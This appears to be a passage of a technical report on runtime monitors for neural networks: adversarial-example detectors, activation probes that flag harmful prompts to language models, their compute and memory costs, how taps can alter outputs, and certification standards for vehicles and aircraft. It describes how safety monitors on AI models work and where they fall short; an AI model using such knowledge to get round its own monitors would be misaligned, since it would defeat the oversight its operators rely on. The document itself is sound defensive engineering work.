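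The smallest detector, D4, caught more attacks than the other three in all eight combinations of four attacks and two datasets. D1 had enough capacity to do just as well. With the classifier's weights for Res2 to Res4 and the weights of D4's two small layers, it would have produced exactly the same outputs as D4. But training didn't find that solution or anything as good. So the classifier's frozen layers gave D4 features that the larger detectors failed to learn from the same images.

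However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of size from that of depth, because the smallest detector also read the latest layer. Sivamani and colleagues report false alarms only for the four detectors together (0.03% in this test), so D4 may have caught more attacks partly by flagging more images in general.

The combined system raises an alarm when at least two detectors do. If the detectors had missed attacks independently of one another, it would have caught about 94% of them. It caught 85.0%, so the detectors often missed the same images. The results for pairs suggest that D1 added little. D1 and D4 together caught 81.3%, compared with 80.1% for D4 alone. (The paper states that both detectors in a pair had to raise the alarm, but then the pair could not have caught more than D1's 65.5%. The figures make sense if one alarm was enough.) The full system used almost 6,000 times as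 many parameters as D4 and missed 15.0% of attacks, compared with 19.9% for D4.

In an earlier experiment, Metzen and colleagues attached much the same small convolutional detector at different depths of a frozen 32-layer ResNet, leaving out pooling steps at the later positions, where the grids were already small. They used an early-to-middle position for most attacks but a later one for the DeepFool attack. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) concluded from this work that no single detector was universal and that a defender would need several. This is a better reason to use several detectors than their total size is.

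The observer results also come from favourable conditions. Sivamani and colleagues used tiny images, and they trained and tested the detectors on the same attack. The attacker knew the classifier's weights but did not know about the detectors. The researchers left unseen attacks and larger images to future work.

### Parameters, arithmetic and memory traffic

A monitor's parameter count is a poor guide to how much computation it needs. Res2 has a sixteenth as many weights as Res4, but it uses each one at 256 positions instead of 16, so both groups need the same 134 million multiplications. So although the four observers have 2.7 times the classifier's parameters, they need only about 1.45 times its arithmetic.

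The same effect determines how many weights and multiplications a tap saves. The layers before D1's tap hold only 1.3% of the classifier's weights but account for more than a quarter of its multiplications. D1 is therefore hardly smaller than a full copy of the classifier that takes the picture as input, but it needs noticeably less computation.

Monitors for language models are now tiny compared with the models themselves. Iris, the probe on the language model Beam, has 349,697 parameters according to Alfano and colleagues, or about one for every 1.4 million in Beam. The first step, which reduces 5,120 activations to 64 features, contains 94% of Iris's parameters. The d times h rule gives 5,120 × 64 = 327,680 parameters for this step.

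Iris needs about 688,000 arithmetic operations per token. Beam uses 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token, which takes roughly 46 billion operations. Iris's share of the arithmetic is therefore about 0.0015%, which is negligible, though about 20 times its share of the parameters.

Two probes of similar size can also need very different amounts of arithmetic. Alfano and colleagues tested a full-attention probe, which compares each token with all the tokens before it. It has only about a fifth more weights than Iris, but every earlier token adds 1,024 operations. Over a conversation of 19,000 tokens, close to the median in their data, it averages about 10.5 million operations per token, 15 times as many as Iris, and it was no better at locating harm.

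Moving data between memory and processors can matter more than the monitor's size. With a prompt of a million tokens and a model of width 5,120, one layer's activations fill about 10 gigabytes at two bytes per number, while a probe the size of Iris fits in less than a megabyte. Kramár and colleagues needed far more resources to train on long prompts because the activations didn't fit in their processors' memory, so the program had to keep swapping data in and out.

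A monitor that updates a running summary doesn't have to store all those activations during use, but it still has to read about 10 kilobytes for every token. For the observer networks, by contrast, the four taps copy less than half a megabyte per image, while the detectors' weights take up about 120 megabytes, at four bytes per number. Images processed together can share one loading of the weights, but each image's activations still have to be copied.

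Alfano and colleagues warn that their operation counts omit memory movement and communication. The counts are useful for comparing designs, but an engineer can't calculate the delay from them.

### What more parameters buy

In recent tests on language models, making a probe larger has usually helped only a little. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) compares linear probes with networks of one and three hidden layers on the simple task of telling positive film reviews from negative ones. The table gives the accuracy when the probe reads the prompt, averaged over four layers of each model.

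| Base network | Linear probe | One hidden layer | Three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 85.5% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.2% | 85.9% | 85.7% |

The extra layers changed the result by less than one percentage point, usually for the worse. The position of the tap mattered far more. Probes on an early block averaged about 75%, and probes on the middle, three-quarter and final blocks about 90%. Sentiment is an easy target, though, so these results don't rule out a benefit from extra layers on harder tasks.

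Results on misuse also give little evidence that a larger monitor works better. Doubling the attention heads in the selected Gemini probe from 10 to 20 left its weighted error almost unchanged (2.64% with 10 heads, 2.74% with 20). On Beam, a probe that scores each token separately needed nearly twice as much arithmetic as Iris and was worse at locating harm. Iris's advantage comes from its memory of earlier tokens, which adds only about 16,000 weights. It seems better to use parameters for something the base network's activations don't already provide in a convenient form than to widen the probe.

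Some researchers still use much larger probes. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a six-layer network on the final activations of Llama-3.1-8B to detect harmful content. They report 12.6 million parameters, but the layers they list add up to about 13.9 million (the first two alone account for 12.6 million). By either count, the probe is less than 0.2% of the size of the base network.

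The monitor built by Khatri and colleagues, which has 13.9 million parameters, reached an F1 score of 82.7 on the BeaverTails benchmark and 83.5 on AEGIS 2.0. WildGuard, a language model with 7 billion parameters that reads the text, scored 84.4 and 81.9. But Khatri and colleagues took the text monitors' scores from other papers, and they didn't report a linear probe on the same activations. Their conclusion that safety information is "organized in linearly separable form" suggests that a probe with 4,097 parameters might have done nearly as well. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether a monitor needs 13.9 million parameters to reach these scores.

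### A monitor that grows when the prompt is difficult

Most prompts are easy to classify, so a fixed large monitor wastes most of its work. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, designed a monitor that can stop early. It starts as a linear probe and adds terms that depend on products of activations. With all terms up to order n, the score is

m(z) = w₀ + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ

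where k runs from 2 to n and r from 1 to R. Training sets the vectors w and uₖᵣ and the numbers w₀ and λₖᵣ. R, called the rank, controls how many products of each order the monitor can capture.

In the earlier example of two sensors, the monitor should flag (0, 2) and (2, 0) but not (0, 0) or (2, 2). No linear probe can do this. A single second-order term with u = (1, −1) is enough, because it computes (a − b)², which is 4 for both bad cases and 0 for both good ones.

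Writing the terms this way keeps the monitor small. Gemma 3 27B, one of the language models in the tests, has a width of 5,376. A separate weight for every ordered pair of activations would take about 29 million parameters, and one for every ordered group of five would take about 4.5 × 10¹⁸. With R = 64, each order from two to five needs 64 × 5,376 + 64 = 344,128 parameters. The order-five monitor has 1,381,889 parameters in total, including the linear probe's 5,377.

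Oldfield and colleagues train the monitor one order at a time. They fit the linear probe and freeze it, then fit the second-order term to improve on it, freeze that, and continue with the higher orders. The formula can then be cut off after any order and still work as a monitor. Cut off after the linear term, it is the original linear probe. When they trained only the complete formula, the shortened versions were unreliable.

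In use, the program turns the score into a probability after each order and stops if the answer is clear. With a setting of 0.1, it stops if the probability is at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. If 98% of prompts stop after the linear probe and 2% go through all five orders, the average prompt uses about 33,000 parameters, or 2.4% of the full monitor's parameters. In the tests, stopping early often matched the full monitor's accuracy while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe.

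The gain from the full monitor was modest. The table shows F1 scores with Gemma 3 27B as the base network on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many disguised attacks.

| Monitor | Parameters | F1, layer 40 | F1, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 5,377 | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | about 1.4 million | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| Polynomial, all five orders | about 1.4 million | 88.5 | 88.9 |

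At layer 40, making the monitor 257 times larger added 1.6 points. Moving the linear probe to layer 32, which did better on the validation data, added 1.2 points with no extra parameters. On three other base networks, the full polynomial beat the linear probe by between 0.04 and 1.4 points.

The differences were larger for some kinds of harm than these averages suggest. For prompts about private information and for those about social stereotypes, the full polynomial was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe at layer 40. A developer who looked only at the overall score might therefore choose a monitor that is too small for some kinds of harm. The full polynomial also transferred better to ToxicChat, a different collection with its own definition of harm, where it wrongly flagged 8.0% of the harmless prompts, compared with 12.5% for the linear probe, and caught 82%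 of the toxic ones, compared with 79%.

Adding more terms doesn't always help. Oldfield and colleagues report that performance often didn't rise steadily as they added orders, and that it levelled off when they extended the monitor to order ten. Ranks from 32 to 256 gave similar results, but a rank of 1 often brought no reliable improvement. The monitor's input is the average of all the tokens in a prompt, so adding orders can't recover a short harmful passage that the averaging has hidden.

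### Compared with a monitor that reads the raw input

A fair test of how much arithmetic a tap saves compares it with a monitor that reads the raw input and has the same training data. Cunningham and colleagues came close to this with their detectors for requests about biological weapons. They trained the text classifiers on the same prompts as the probes and built them from the same family of models as the base network. Their moving-average probe, which they assumed needed 0.1% of the base network's arithmetic, beat the classifier that needed 2%, so reading activations replaced a text monitor that needed at least 20 times as much arithmetic.

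Cunningham and colleagues also retrained copies of the base network's last 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers as classifiers. The larger versions showed no clear improvement over the single layer. The retrained last layer also did better on new kinds of attack than its error on the validation data suggested. They attribute this to the large base network, whose frozen layers had learned from far more text than the monitor's training prompts. The monitor could use that knowledge without storing it in its own parameters.

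The saving looks smaller when the competing text monitor is well designed. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) presents text monitors with 86 million and 304 million parameters. On WildGuardMix, both perform close to WildGuard, which scores 88.9. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a text monitor with 0.3 billion parameters that beats several much larger ones, including ShieldGemma with 27 billion. The paper also finds that larger text monitors are not reliably more accurate.

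On ordinary harmful prompts, a linear probe with about 5,000 parameters comes within one or two points of WildGuard, which has 7 billion, but a text monitor with 86 million parameters can apparently get close too. At roughly two operations per parameter for each token, that monitor would add about 0.3% to the arithmetic of a base network with 27 billion parameters. This is still little, though far more than a linear probe adds, and the text monitor needs no access to the base network's activations. The case for reading activations is stronger where small text monitors fall well short, as they did on the biological weapons prompts.

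## Whether reading leaves the running network undisturbed

Even a monitor with very few parameters can disturb the network it reads. "Undisturbed" can mean three things: the network's weights stay the same, its outputs stay the same, or it runs as fast and has as much memory as before. Freezing the network guarantees only the first. An engineer can confirm this by comparing checksums, short numbers computed from every byte of the weight file, from before and after installing the monitor.

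Reading z may change the output y, even though y doesn't depend on m in the equations at the start. Those equations assume exact arithmetic, whereas a real computer rounds after nearly every step. The program that computes y may have to change so that the monitor can read z, and this may change the rounding.

### Hooks that write as well as read

Many taps use the hooks described earlier. In PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, a hook can return nothing or a new value that replaces the layer's output, according to PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*. A hook that rescales activations for the monitor and returns the result therefore changes what the network computes. The page also warns that the kind of hook it describes, which attaches to every layer at once, is only for debugging and profiling.

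A hook can do the same damage without returning anything if it overwrites the activations in memory. In the small network from earlier, the activations were (1, 1, 1.5), the output weights were (1, −1, 2) and the answer was 3. Suppose the hook subtracts an average value of 0.5 from each activation before scoring them, and stores the results in the same place. The output layer then receives (0.5, 0.5, 1) and the answer drops to 2, although none of the nine weights has changed.

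Overwriting a layer's input can still change the network's output. An older version of PyTorch's documentation, *torch.nn.modules.module.register module forward hook*, notes that this has no effect on the layer's own calculation, which has already finished. But many networks use the same input again. In a ResNet, a shortcut connection adds it back a few layers later, so the altered numbers would reach the output.

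To leave the network undisturbed, the hook should copy the activations, work only on the copy and return nothing. Copying also protects the monitor, because some networks overwrite a layer's output to save memory, for instance when they apply ReLU. A monitor that kept only a pointer to the original would then read the wrong numbers.

### Merged operations and rounding

A correct hook can still change how the network runs. To save time, a compiler merges neighbouring operations into one program for the graphics processor (GPU), which avoids writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back. If the monitor needs one of those results, the compiler may have to split the merged program.

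This can affect rounding as well as speed. GitCode's *Explanation of Automatic Fusion Module Precision Consistency*, the documentation for one such compiler, explains that separate operations each round their results to 16 bits, while a merged program keeps 32 bits until the final rounding. For example, bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. If a program computes 256 + 1 and stores the sum in bfloat16, the result is 256, and subtracting 256 gives 0. A merged program that keeps the sum in 32 bits gets 1.

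Both programs are correct, and the merged one is usually more accurate. But a network tested in merged form may give slightly different outputs once the tap has split the calculation. In the discussion *FMAs (and softmax (and floating point)) considered harmful*, PyTorch's developers write that they have not guaranteed identical results from the two forms and that compiled code may round less often. Something similar may happen even without a compiler of this kind. In *Print statement changes behaviour of kernel calculation(upsample code ran on cpu)*, a user reports that printing intermediate values changed the precision of the final output, though a single forum post is weak evidence.

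For language models, the issue arises where many probes read. vLLM, a popular program for running these models, can merge the addition to the residual stream with the normalisation step that follows, as vLLM's *Fusion torch.compile passes* describes. Later layers also use the sum, so vLLM has to store it. A tap can therefore read the stored sum without breaking the merge, but it can't do the same for a value used only inside the merged step.

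Hooks can also prevent merging across a larger part of the network. Constable (2023) explains in *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support* that hooks on certain common layers force PyTorch's compiler to run those layers outside the compiled program, which may slow the model considerably. Some of vLLM's merges work only if the compiler processes the whole model at once, so such hooks could disable them too.

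Adding or removing a hook after compilation can also fail unnoticed, because the compiled program doesn't check for such changes by default. A new monitor might receive no activations while the network's outputs look undisturbed, and a hook that an engineer has removed might still run. Constable describes a setting that makes the program check for these changes but slows it somewhat. Installing the hook before compilation and leaving it in place avoids the problem.

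### How a delay can change the answer

It would be convenient to treat changes in timing and changes in output as separate problems. On a busy language-model server, they are connected.

Timing can affect a network's results through the order of addition. Because computers round, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), so PyTorch doesn't guarantee bitwise identical results for mathematically identical calculations (*Numerical accuracy*, 2021). Some GPU programs split a long sum into parts and add the parts in whatever order they finish, which varies from run to run, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) illustrates. With such a program, a tap that delayed one part could directly change the result.

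*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, reports that language models rarely use sums of this kind when they generate text. Variation usually comes from the batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. The server's GPU programs add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The company sent the same request to a large model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times with random sampling switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

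Both answers are correct, but *LLM-42* (2026) points out that one different token can change the rest of a text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that small rounding differences early in a reasoning model's answer can lead to a different chain of thought and affect accuracy.

A monitor can cause this without directly changing any activations. If it slows the server, more requests queue up, the batches grow and the rounding changes. If it takes up memory, the server has less room for its KV cache and may have to discard and recompute earlier results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, measured how much such variations matter by giving vLLM the same text under different conditions and comparing the model's logits, the raw scores for every possible next token. The table shows how many pairs matched bit for bit.

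| Model and vLLM mode | Different batches | Prompt processed in different pieces | Text read as a prompt or generated | Cache empty or reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, default | 177 of 296 | 49 of 90 | 53 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, batch-invariant | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B, default | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B, batch-invariant | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |

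The batch-invariant mode is meant to make results independent of the batch. It did so in every comparison on Llama but not on Gemma, though both used the same program for the attention step. None of these experiments included a tap, so the claim that a monitor can change the batch, and through it the answer, is inferred from how servers work. The inference is strong because anything that changes the load on a server in default mode can change its outputs.

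*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number of GPUs also affects a model's answers. Moving a model from four GPUs to three, to free one for the monitor, will therefore probably change some outputs. Adding a fifth GPU for the monitor avoids this.

### Copying the activations

In a model of width 8,192, with two bytes per number, one layer produces 8,192 × 2 = 16,384 bytes per token, or about 16 KB. At 10,000 tokens a second, copying one layer means moving about 164 MB a second, and copying every layer of an 80-layer model means moving about 13 GB a second.

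The effect depends on where the data go. A modern data-centre GPU can move several terabytes a second within its own memory, so even 13 GB a second is well under 1% of its capacity. The connection from the GPU to the computer's main processor typically carries only tens of gigabytes a second, so data from the 80 layers would take up a substantial share of it. The load is also uneven, because a server processes prompt tokens much faster than it generates answer tokens.

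An engineer can reduce the traffic by running the monitor's first step on the same processor as the network. The first step of Iris turns Beam's 5,120 activations into 64 features. If a similar step turned 8,192 activations into 64 features, the copy for one layer would shrink from 164 MB a second to about 1.3 MB a second. However, that step would use processor time that the network also needs.

### Sharing a processor

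A monitor can leave the network's outputs unchanged and still take longer to run than the network itself. Rossolini, Biondi and Buttazzo (2021), in *Increasing the Confidence of Deep Neural Networks by Coverage Analysis*, inserted three monitoring layers into a small classifier for pictures of clothing. Each layer examined the activations and passed them on unaltered. Checking only whether each neuron's activation was within its recorded range added 22.9% to the running time. Searching for the nearest stored activations added 1,188%, but reading only the last of the three layers reduced this to 255% with about the same detection performance.

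The two methods ran on different machines with different software, so the gap between them is approximate. The percentages are high because the classifier needs so little computation. On large object detectors, the quantile markers described earlier added as little as 0.3%.

Another disadvantage of Rossolini and colleagues' design is that a crash in a monitoring layer would also stop the network, because the activations pass through that layer to reach the rest of the network. A tap that branches off to the side doesn't have this weakness, as long as nothing waits for its result.

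### The Iris probe on a live server

The best measurements for a language model come from Alfano and colleagues, who ran Iris with Beam in SGLang, another program for serving language models. Beam occupied four GPUs, and Iris either shared one of them or ran alone on a fifth GPU. They replayed the work of 1 to 64 simultaneous users, with two 20-minute runs for each combination of setup and number of users.

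With 64 users, sharing a GPU reduced output by 4.8% and raised the median time to the first token by about a third, from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The 4.8% loss is more than 3,000 times Iris's share of the arithmetic, which is about 0.0015%. With other numbers of users, the loss of output stayed below 8%.

With the fifth GPU, the loss was 0.6%, which is too small to distinguish from zero because the throughput of the server without the probe drifted by up to 1.4% between checks. Some of the 4.8% loss in the shared setup may not be a real slowdown either, because its measurement window was about ten seconds longer, which by itself lowers the throughput figure by roughly 0.8%. Five GPUs with the probe did slightly less work than four had done without it, so the output per GPU fell by about a fifth.

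Throughput also does not measure the delay for each user. The software held back every token until Iris had scored it. At 64 users, the median time for a complete answer was 3.16 seconds without the probe, 3.50 seconds with the probe on the fifth GPU and 3.72 seconds with it on a shared GPU. Even on its own GPU, the monitor made answers take about 11% longer, though it hardly reduced total output.

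Holding tokens back lets the system stop a harmful passage before the user receives it, but it also puts the monitor in the path of every answer. If the monitor stalls, so does the service, and someone has to decide in advance what the software should do. It can release the tokens without a score, which keeps the service running but unmonitored, or it can withhold them, which turns a fault in the monitor into an outage. The researchers' settings included a 30-second limit on waiting for the scorer, which is a long time for a chat user and far too long for a machine that has to react to its surroundings.

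A small monitor can also use a lot of memory. The settings allowed up to 64 GiB for the probe's stored states, although its parameters fit in less than a megabyte.

These results are encouraging for a chat service or a coding assistant. They are mostly medians and throughput figures, so they don't establish a maximum delay. The benchmark also didn't check whether Beam's outputs stayed the same bit for bit.

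### An acceptance test

An engineer who wants to claim non-interference can test for it before the monitor goes into service:

1. Compute a checksum of the weights before and after the test.
2. Run a set of inputs twice without the tap and compare the outputs bit by bit.
3. Run the same inputs with the tap and compare again.
4. Repeat both runs at the highest expected load, and record the longest delay as well as the median.
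5. Make the monitor hang, crash and run out of memory on purpose, and check what the network does.

Step 2 is easy to forget, but if the server can't reproduce its outputs without the tap, a difference in step 3 doesn't show that the tap caused it. The engineer therefore has to hold everything else fixed: the software version, the GPUs, the batches, the way the server divides each prompt, and the contents of the cache. For a language model, the engineer should compare the logits as well as the text, because two runs can produce the same text from slightly different logits.

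For the run without the tap, the engineer should use a fresh build that never contained the hook. Setting the alarm threshold so high that the monitor never fires doesn't stop the activations from being copied, and removing the hook after compilation may have no effect. In the run with the tap, the engineer should also count the monitor's scores to check that it received every input.

A reproducible mode can hold the arithmetic fixed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes one in SGLang that builds on the work of Thinking Machines Lab. These modes are slower. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM, 55 seconds with the first reproducible version and 42 seconds after an improvement. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a later slowdown of about 34% in SGLang.

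Many operators will not accept that slowdown in daily use, and a test in the slow mode is weak evidence about the fast one, where the compiler may merge different operations. For them, it is better to test the fast version with fixed batches. Thinking Machines Lab found that a server given exactly the same set of requests produces the same outputs, even with the ordinary GPU programs. The engineer can therefore replay identical batches of several sizes, with and without the tap, to see whether the tap changes the calculation itself. This test doesn't cover output changes that arise when the monitor alters batching under real load, which only a reproducible mode can rule out.

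If the outputs differ every time in the same way, the two builds probably round differently. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) describes how two versions of a program can each be repeatable and still produce different outputs. The operator can then look for a different place to read, or treat the network with the tap as a new version and repeat the original safety tests on it. Repeating the tests is sound, but avoiding them is one of the main attractions of a monitor that people can add to a finished system.

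Qin and colleagues proved mathematically that their serving program, Vosti, produces the same logits however it schedules requests, which is a stronger guarantee than testing can offer. Its outputs also matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. The proof relies on some unverified components, including the compiler, and anyone who added a tap would have to extend the proof to cover it. Vosti is slower than the default modes of vLLM and SGLang.

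### What 3,000 clean trials prove

If the engineer runs 3,000 independent trials and finds no difference, the true rate of differences, p, may still be above zero. The chance of seeing none in 3,000 trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.001. So with 95% confidence, the tap changes at most about 0.1% of outputs. For n trials with no differences, the 95% upper bound is approximately 3/n.

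Alfano and colleagues apply similar reasoning to false alarms. Some of their text classifiers flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, and the researchers give an upper limit of 0.12% instead of reporting the risk as zero. (They use a slightly more cautious formula, since 3/n would give 0.09%.)

For a service with a million requests a day, a limit of 0.1% allows up to 1,000 changed outputs daily. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials with no changed outputs.

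The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Three thousand tokens from one answer don't count as 3,000 trials, because one early change affects everything after it. Repeating the same prompt 3,000 times tests only that prompt. Short answers can also hide differences. If Thinking Machines Lab had stopped after 100 tokens, all 1,000 answers would have looked identical.

The same calculation applies to delays. If the longest delay in 3,000 independent trials was 40 milliseconds, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.1% of requests under the same load will take longer, but can't tell from the trials how much longer. A firm upper limit has to come from the design, for example a network that never waits for the monitor, or a timeout after which the system switches to a safe fallback.

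## Why non-interference matters in safety-critical systems

The usual reason to show non-interference is to keep existing test results for the base network valid. For a car or an aircraft, those results are a large part of the case for letting it carry passengers.

### The argument, step by step

| Step | Engineering fact or assumption? |
|---|---|
| Engineers tested the base network in a fixed form. | Fact, if the deployed weights and software match the tested version |
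| The test results describe that form of the network. | Fact for the test conditions, assumption for everyday use |
| The monitor doesn't change the network's outputs, timing or resources beyond a stated limit. | Fact as far as the measurements reach, assumption beyond that |
| The network's test results therefore remain valid. | Follows from the lines above, but an authority still has to agree |
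| Engineers can therefore add, replace or remove the monitor without repeating all the tests. | Sound for tests of the network alone, often wrong for tests of the whole machine |

People who work on certification assume that a network stays fixed once it is in service. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written for a group that included Airbus, Renault and the French railway company SNCF, covers only systems that finish learning before they enter service. The paper calls this restriction reasonable and pragmatic.

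The reason that test results belong to one version of a network is visible in the definition of its error rate. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write it as

G = Σₓ [N(x) ≠ f(x)] · O(x)

Here N(x) is the network's answer to input x and f(x) is the correct answer. The bracket is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they agree. O(x) is the operational profile, the probability of meeting input x in use. For a given profile, G equals the probability of failure on demand, a measure of reliability in the general safety standard IEC 61508.

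Retraining changes N, so some of the brackets flip between 0 and 1, and nobody knows which ones without testing again. But the rate also depends on O. Suppose a network is wrong on 0.5% of clear pictures and 8% of foggy ones. If 5% of pictures are foggy, its error rate is about 0.9%. In a region where 30% are foggy, the same frozen network has an error rate of about 2.8%. Freezing the weights therefore preserves the test evidence only for conditions similar to those in the test.

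A monitor that only reads changes neither the network nor its outputs. A monitor that acts can change the outputs, because the network's next input depends on what the machine does. If an alarm makes a car brake, the next picture shows a different scene than it would have otherwise. The network still gives the same answer to any given picture, so results from recorded pictures remain valid, but results from test drives of the complete car may not. The last step of the argument is therefore the weakest, because the engineer doesn't have to repeat the network's own tests but does have to test the new monitor and the machine's reactions to it.

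Removing a monitor doesn't change the network's results, but it can weaken the manufacturer's argument that the car is safe if that argument relies on the monitor to catch some of the network's errors.

The evidence is worth protecting because it is hard to collect. The usual limit on the probability of a catastrophic fault in a civil aircraft's electronics is one in a billion per flight hour. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without such a fault, or about 340,000 years. Test results also matter more for a neural network than for conventional software, which has written requirements and instructions that reviewers can check. A neural network's behaviour comes mainly from its training data, as Delseny and colleagues point out, so reviewers have less to check.

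### The Copilot constraints

The same problem arose earlier with conventional flight software. Pike, Goodloe and colleagues (2010), in *Copilot*, presented a language for writing monitors for hard real-time systems, in which a correct result that arrives late counts as a failure. Two years later, Pike, Wegmann and colleagues (2012), in *Copilot*, summarised what such a monitor has to respect:

- **Functionality:** the monitor can't change the behaviour of the program it watches, unless that program has violated its specification.
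- **Certifiability:** the monitor must not make it onerous to certify the program again.
- **Timing:** the monitor must not interfere with the program's timing.
- **Size, weight and power:** the monitor must stay within the machine's limits on all three, including memory and extra hardware.

*Towards Automotive Software Health Management* proposes the same constraints for cars and adds that a monitor needs fixed upper limits on its running time and memory. A low average running time isn't enough, because a single slow run could make the system miss a deadline.

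Most monitoring tools at the time inserted their checks into the program's source code. This can change the order in which the program executes its instructions and how long it takes to run. Copilot instead reads the program's variables at regular intervals. For example, a rule might require an engine to shut off immediately if its temperature rises by more than 2.3 degrees within 0.2 seconds. The monitor reads the temperature every 0.1 seconds, compares each reading with the one two steps earlier, and checks whether the shut-off signal is on. Copilot turns such rules into small programs that use constant time and memory and can run in gaps in the main program's schedule or on a separate processor.

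A monitor that reads a variable at intervals can miss a value or read the same one twice. Suppose the variable should repeat the pattern 0, 1, 1. If its values are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 but the monitor misses the second 0, it reads 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and raises a false alarm. If the values are incorrectly 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 and the monitor reads the first 1 twice, the sequence looks correct. Pike and colleagues give the program and the monitor a shared clock and a fixed schedule. The monitor can then still miss a fault, but every alarm indicates a real problem in the program, the monitor or their synchronisation.

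The equivalent mistake with a neural network is to read a layer's memory while the network is overwriting it with values from the next picture. The monitor would then score a mixture of values from two pictures.

Copilot's separation is stricter than that of many taps. A hook adds instructions to the software that runs the network, so flight software standards would treat it as a change to the program, even though the weights are the same. An engineer can avoid this by building in the tap before testing begins. The tested version then copies z to a fixed place at a fixed time, and later monitors can read it there without changing the network's software. This works only for layers the engineer chose in advance, so it is a good idea to include a few spare ones.

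Pike and colleagues are also more careful about certification than much of the later work on neural networks. In 2010 they wrote that their method might make recertifying a program less onerous, but that they could not claim it would remove the need to do so. Schotschneider and colleagues state without this reservation that non-intrusive monitors preserve certification. The older, narrower claim is easier to defend. Copilot has since become an open-source NASA tool, and SoS-VO's *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification* describes how Copilot's developers can now certify the monitors it generates for safety-critical use.

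### Freedom from interference and independence

ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for hazards from malfunctioning electronics, has two terms for the separation between parts of a system. Freedom from interference is the absence of cascading failures that could lead to the violation of a safety requirement. A failure cascades when it makes another part fail. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* defines independence as the absence of "dependent failure", which includes both cascading failures and common cause failures. In a common cause failure, a single event makes two or more parts fail.

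If a monitor fills the memory it shares with the base network and the network crashes, that is a cascading failure, so the two are not free from interference. If they run on separate computers with one power supply and the supply fails, both stop. Neither caused the other to fail, so they are still free from interference, but they are not independent.

Freedom from interference differs in two ways from non-interference as this report uses the term. First, it permits harmless effects. exida's *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms* explains that even a cascading failure is compatible with freedom from interference if it violates no safety goal. A monitor that delays every answer by two milliseconds may therefore pass if the network still meets its deadline. Second, freedom from interference applies in both directions, so the base network must not interfere with the monitor either. The requirement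 fails, for example, if an overflow in the base network produces a value that crashes the monitor when the car needs it.

Showing that the monitor doesn't disturb the network is enough to keep the network's existing evidence. A manufacturer may also want to accept a less reliable network because the monitor will catch its errors. ISO 26262 lets a manufacturer divide a safety requirement between redundant parts, so that each can meet a lower integrity level than the whole, but the parts must be sufficiently independent. Independence is much harder to show for a monitor that reads the network's own activations, since anything that corrupts z reaches both the monitor and the rest of the network.

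### Guidance for vehicles and aircraft in late 2026

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a flipped bit in memory, but leaves out many of the failures that these monitors are meant to detect. A network that fails to detect a pedestrian while its hardware is working correctly has not malfunctioned in the standard's sense. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers such shortcomings.

Neither was written specifically for machine learning, so ISO (2024) published the specification ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It covers AI in series-production road vehicles and addresses all three sources of risk: inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. It describes properties of AI systems from which a manufacturer can build a safety argument, but it doesn't cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. A manufacturer therefore still has to justify its own choice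 of layer, threshold and false positive rate. On 10 February 2026, ISO marked the specification "to be revised". The part of ISO 26262 that deals with dependent failures has had the same status since July 2024, according to ISO (2018). Both documents remain available.

Aviation is at an earlier stage. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June 2026, EASA released a third issue of its concept paper on AI for ten weeks of comments. These proposals and guidance are not yet settled rules.

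EASA's most recent summary treats monitoring in general terms. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, the agency suggests asking applicants how they will detect declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment (EASA, 2026). It also wants the amount of evidence to match the risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. This leaves much for the applicant and the authority to negotiate. In 2023, Bensalem and colleagues complained that guidelines offered only high-level principles and left the concrete methods open to interpretation, which still seems true of monitors.

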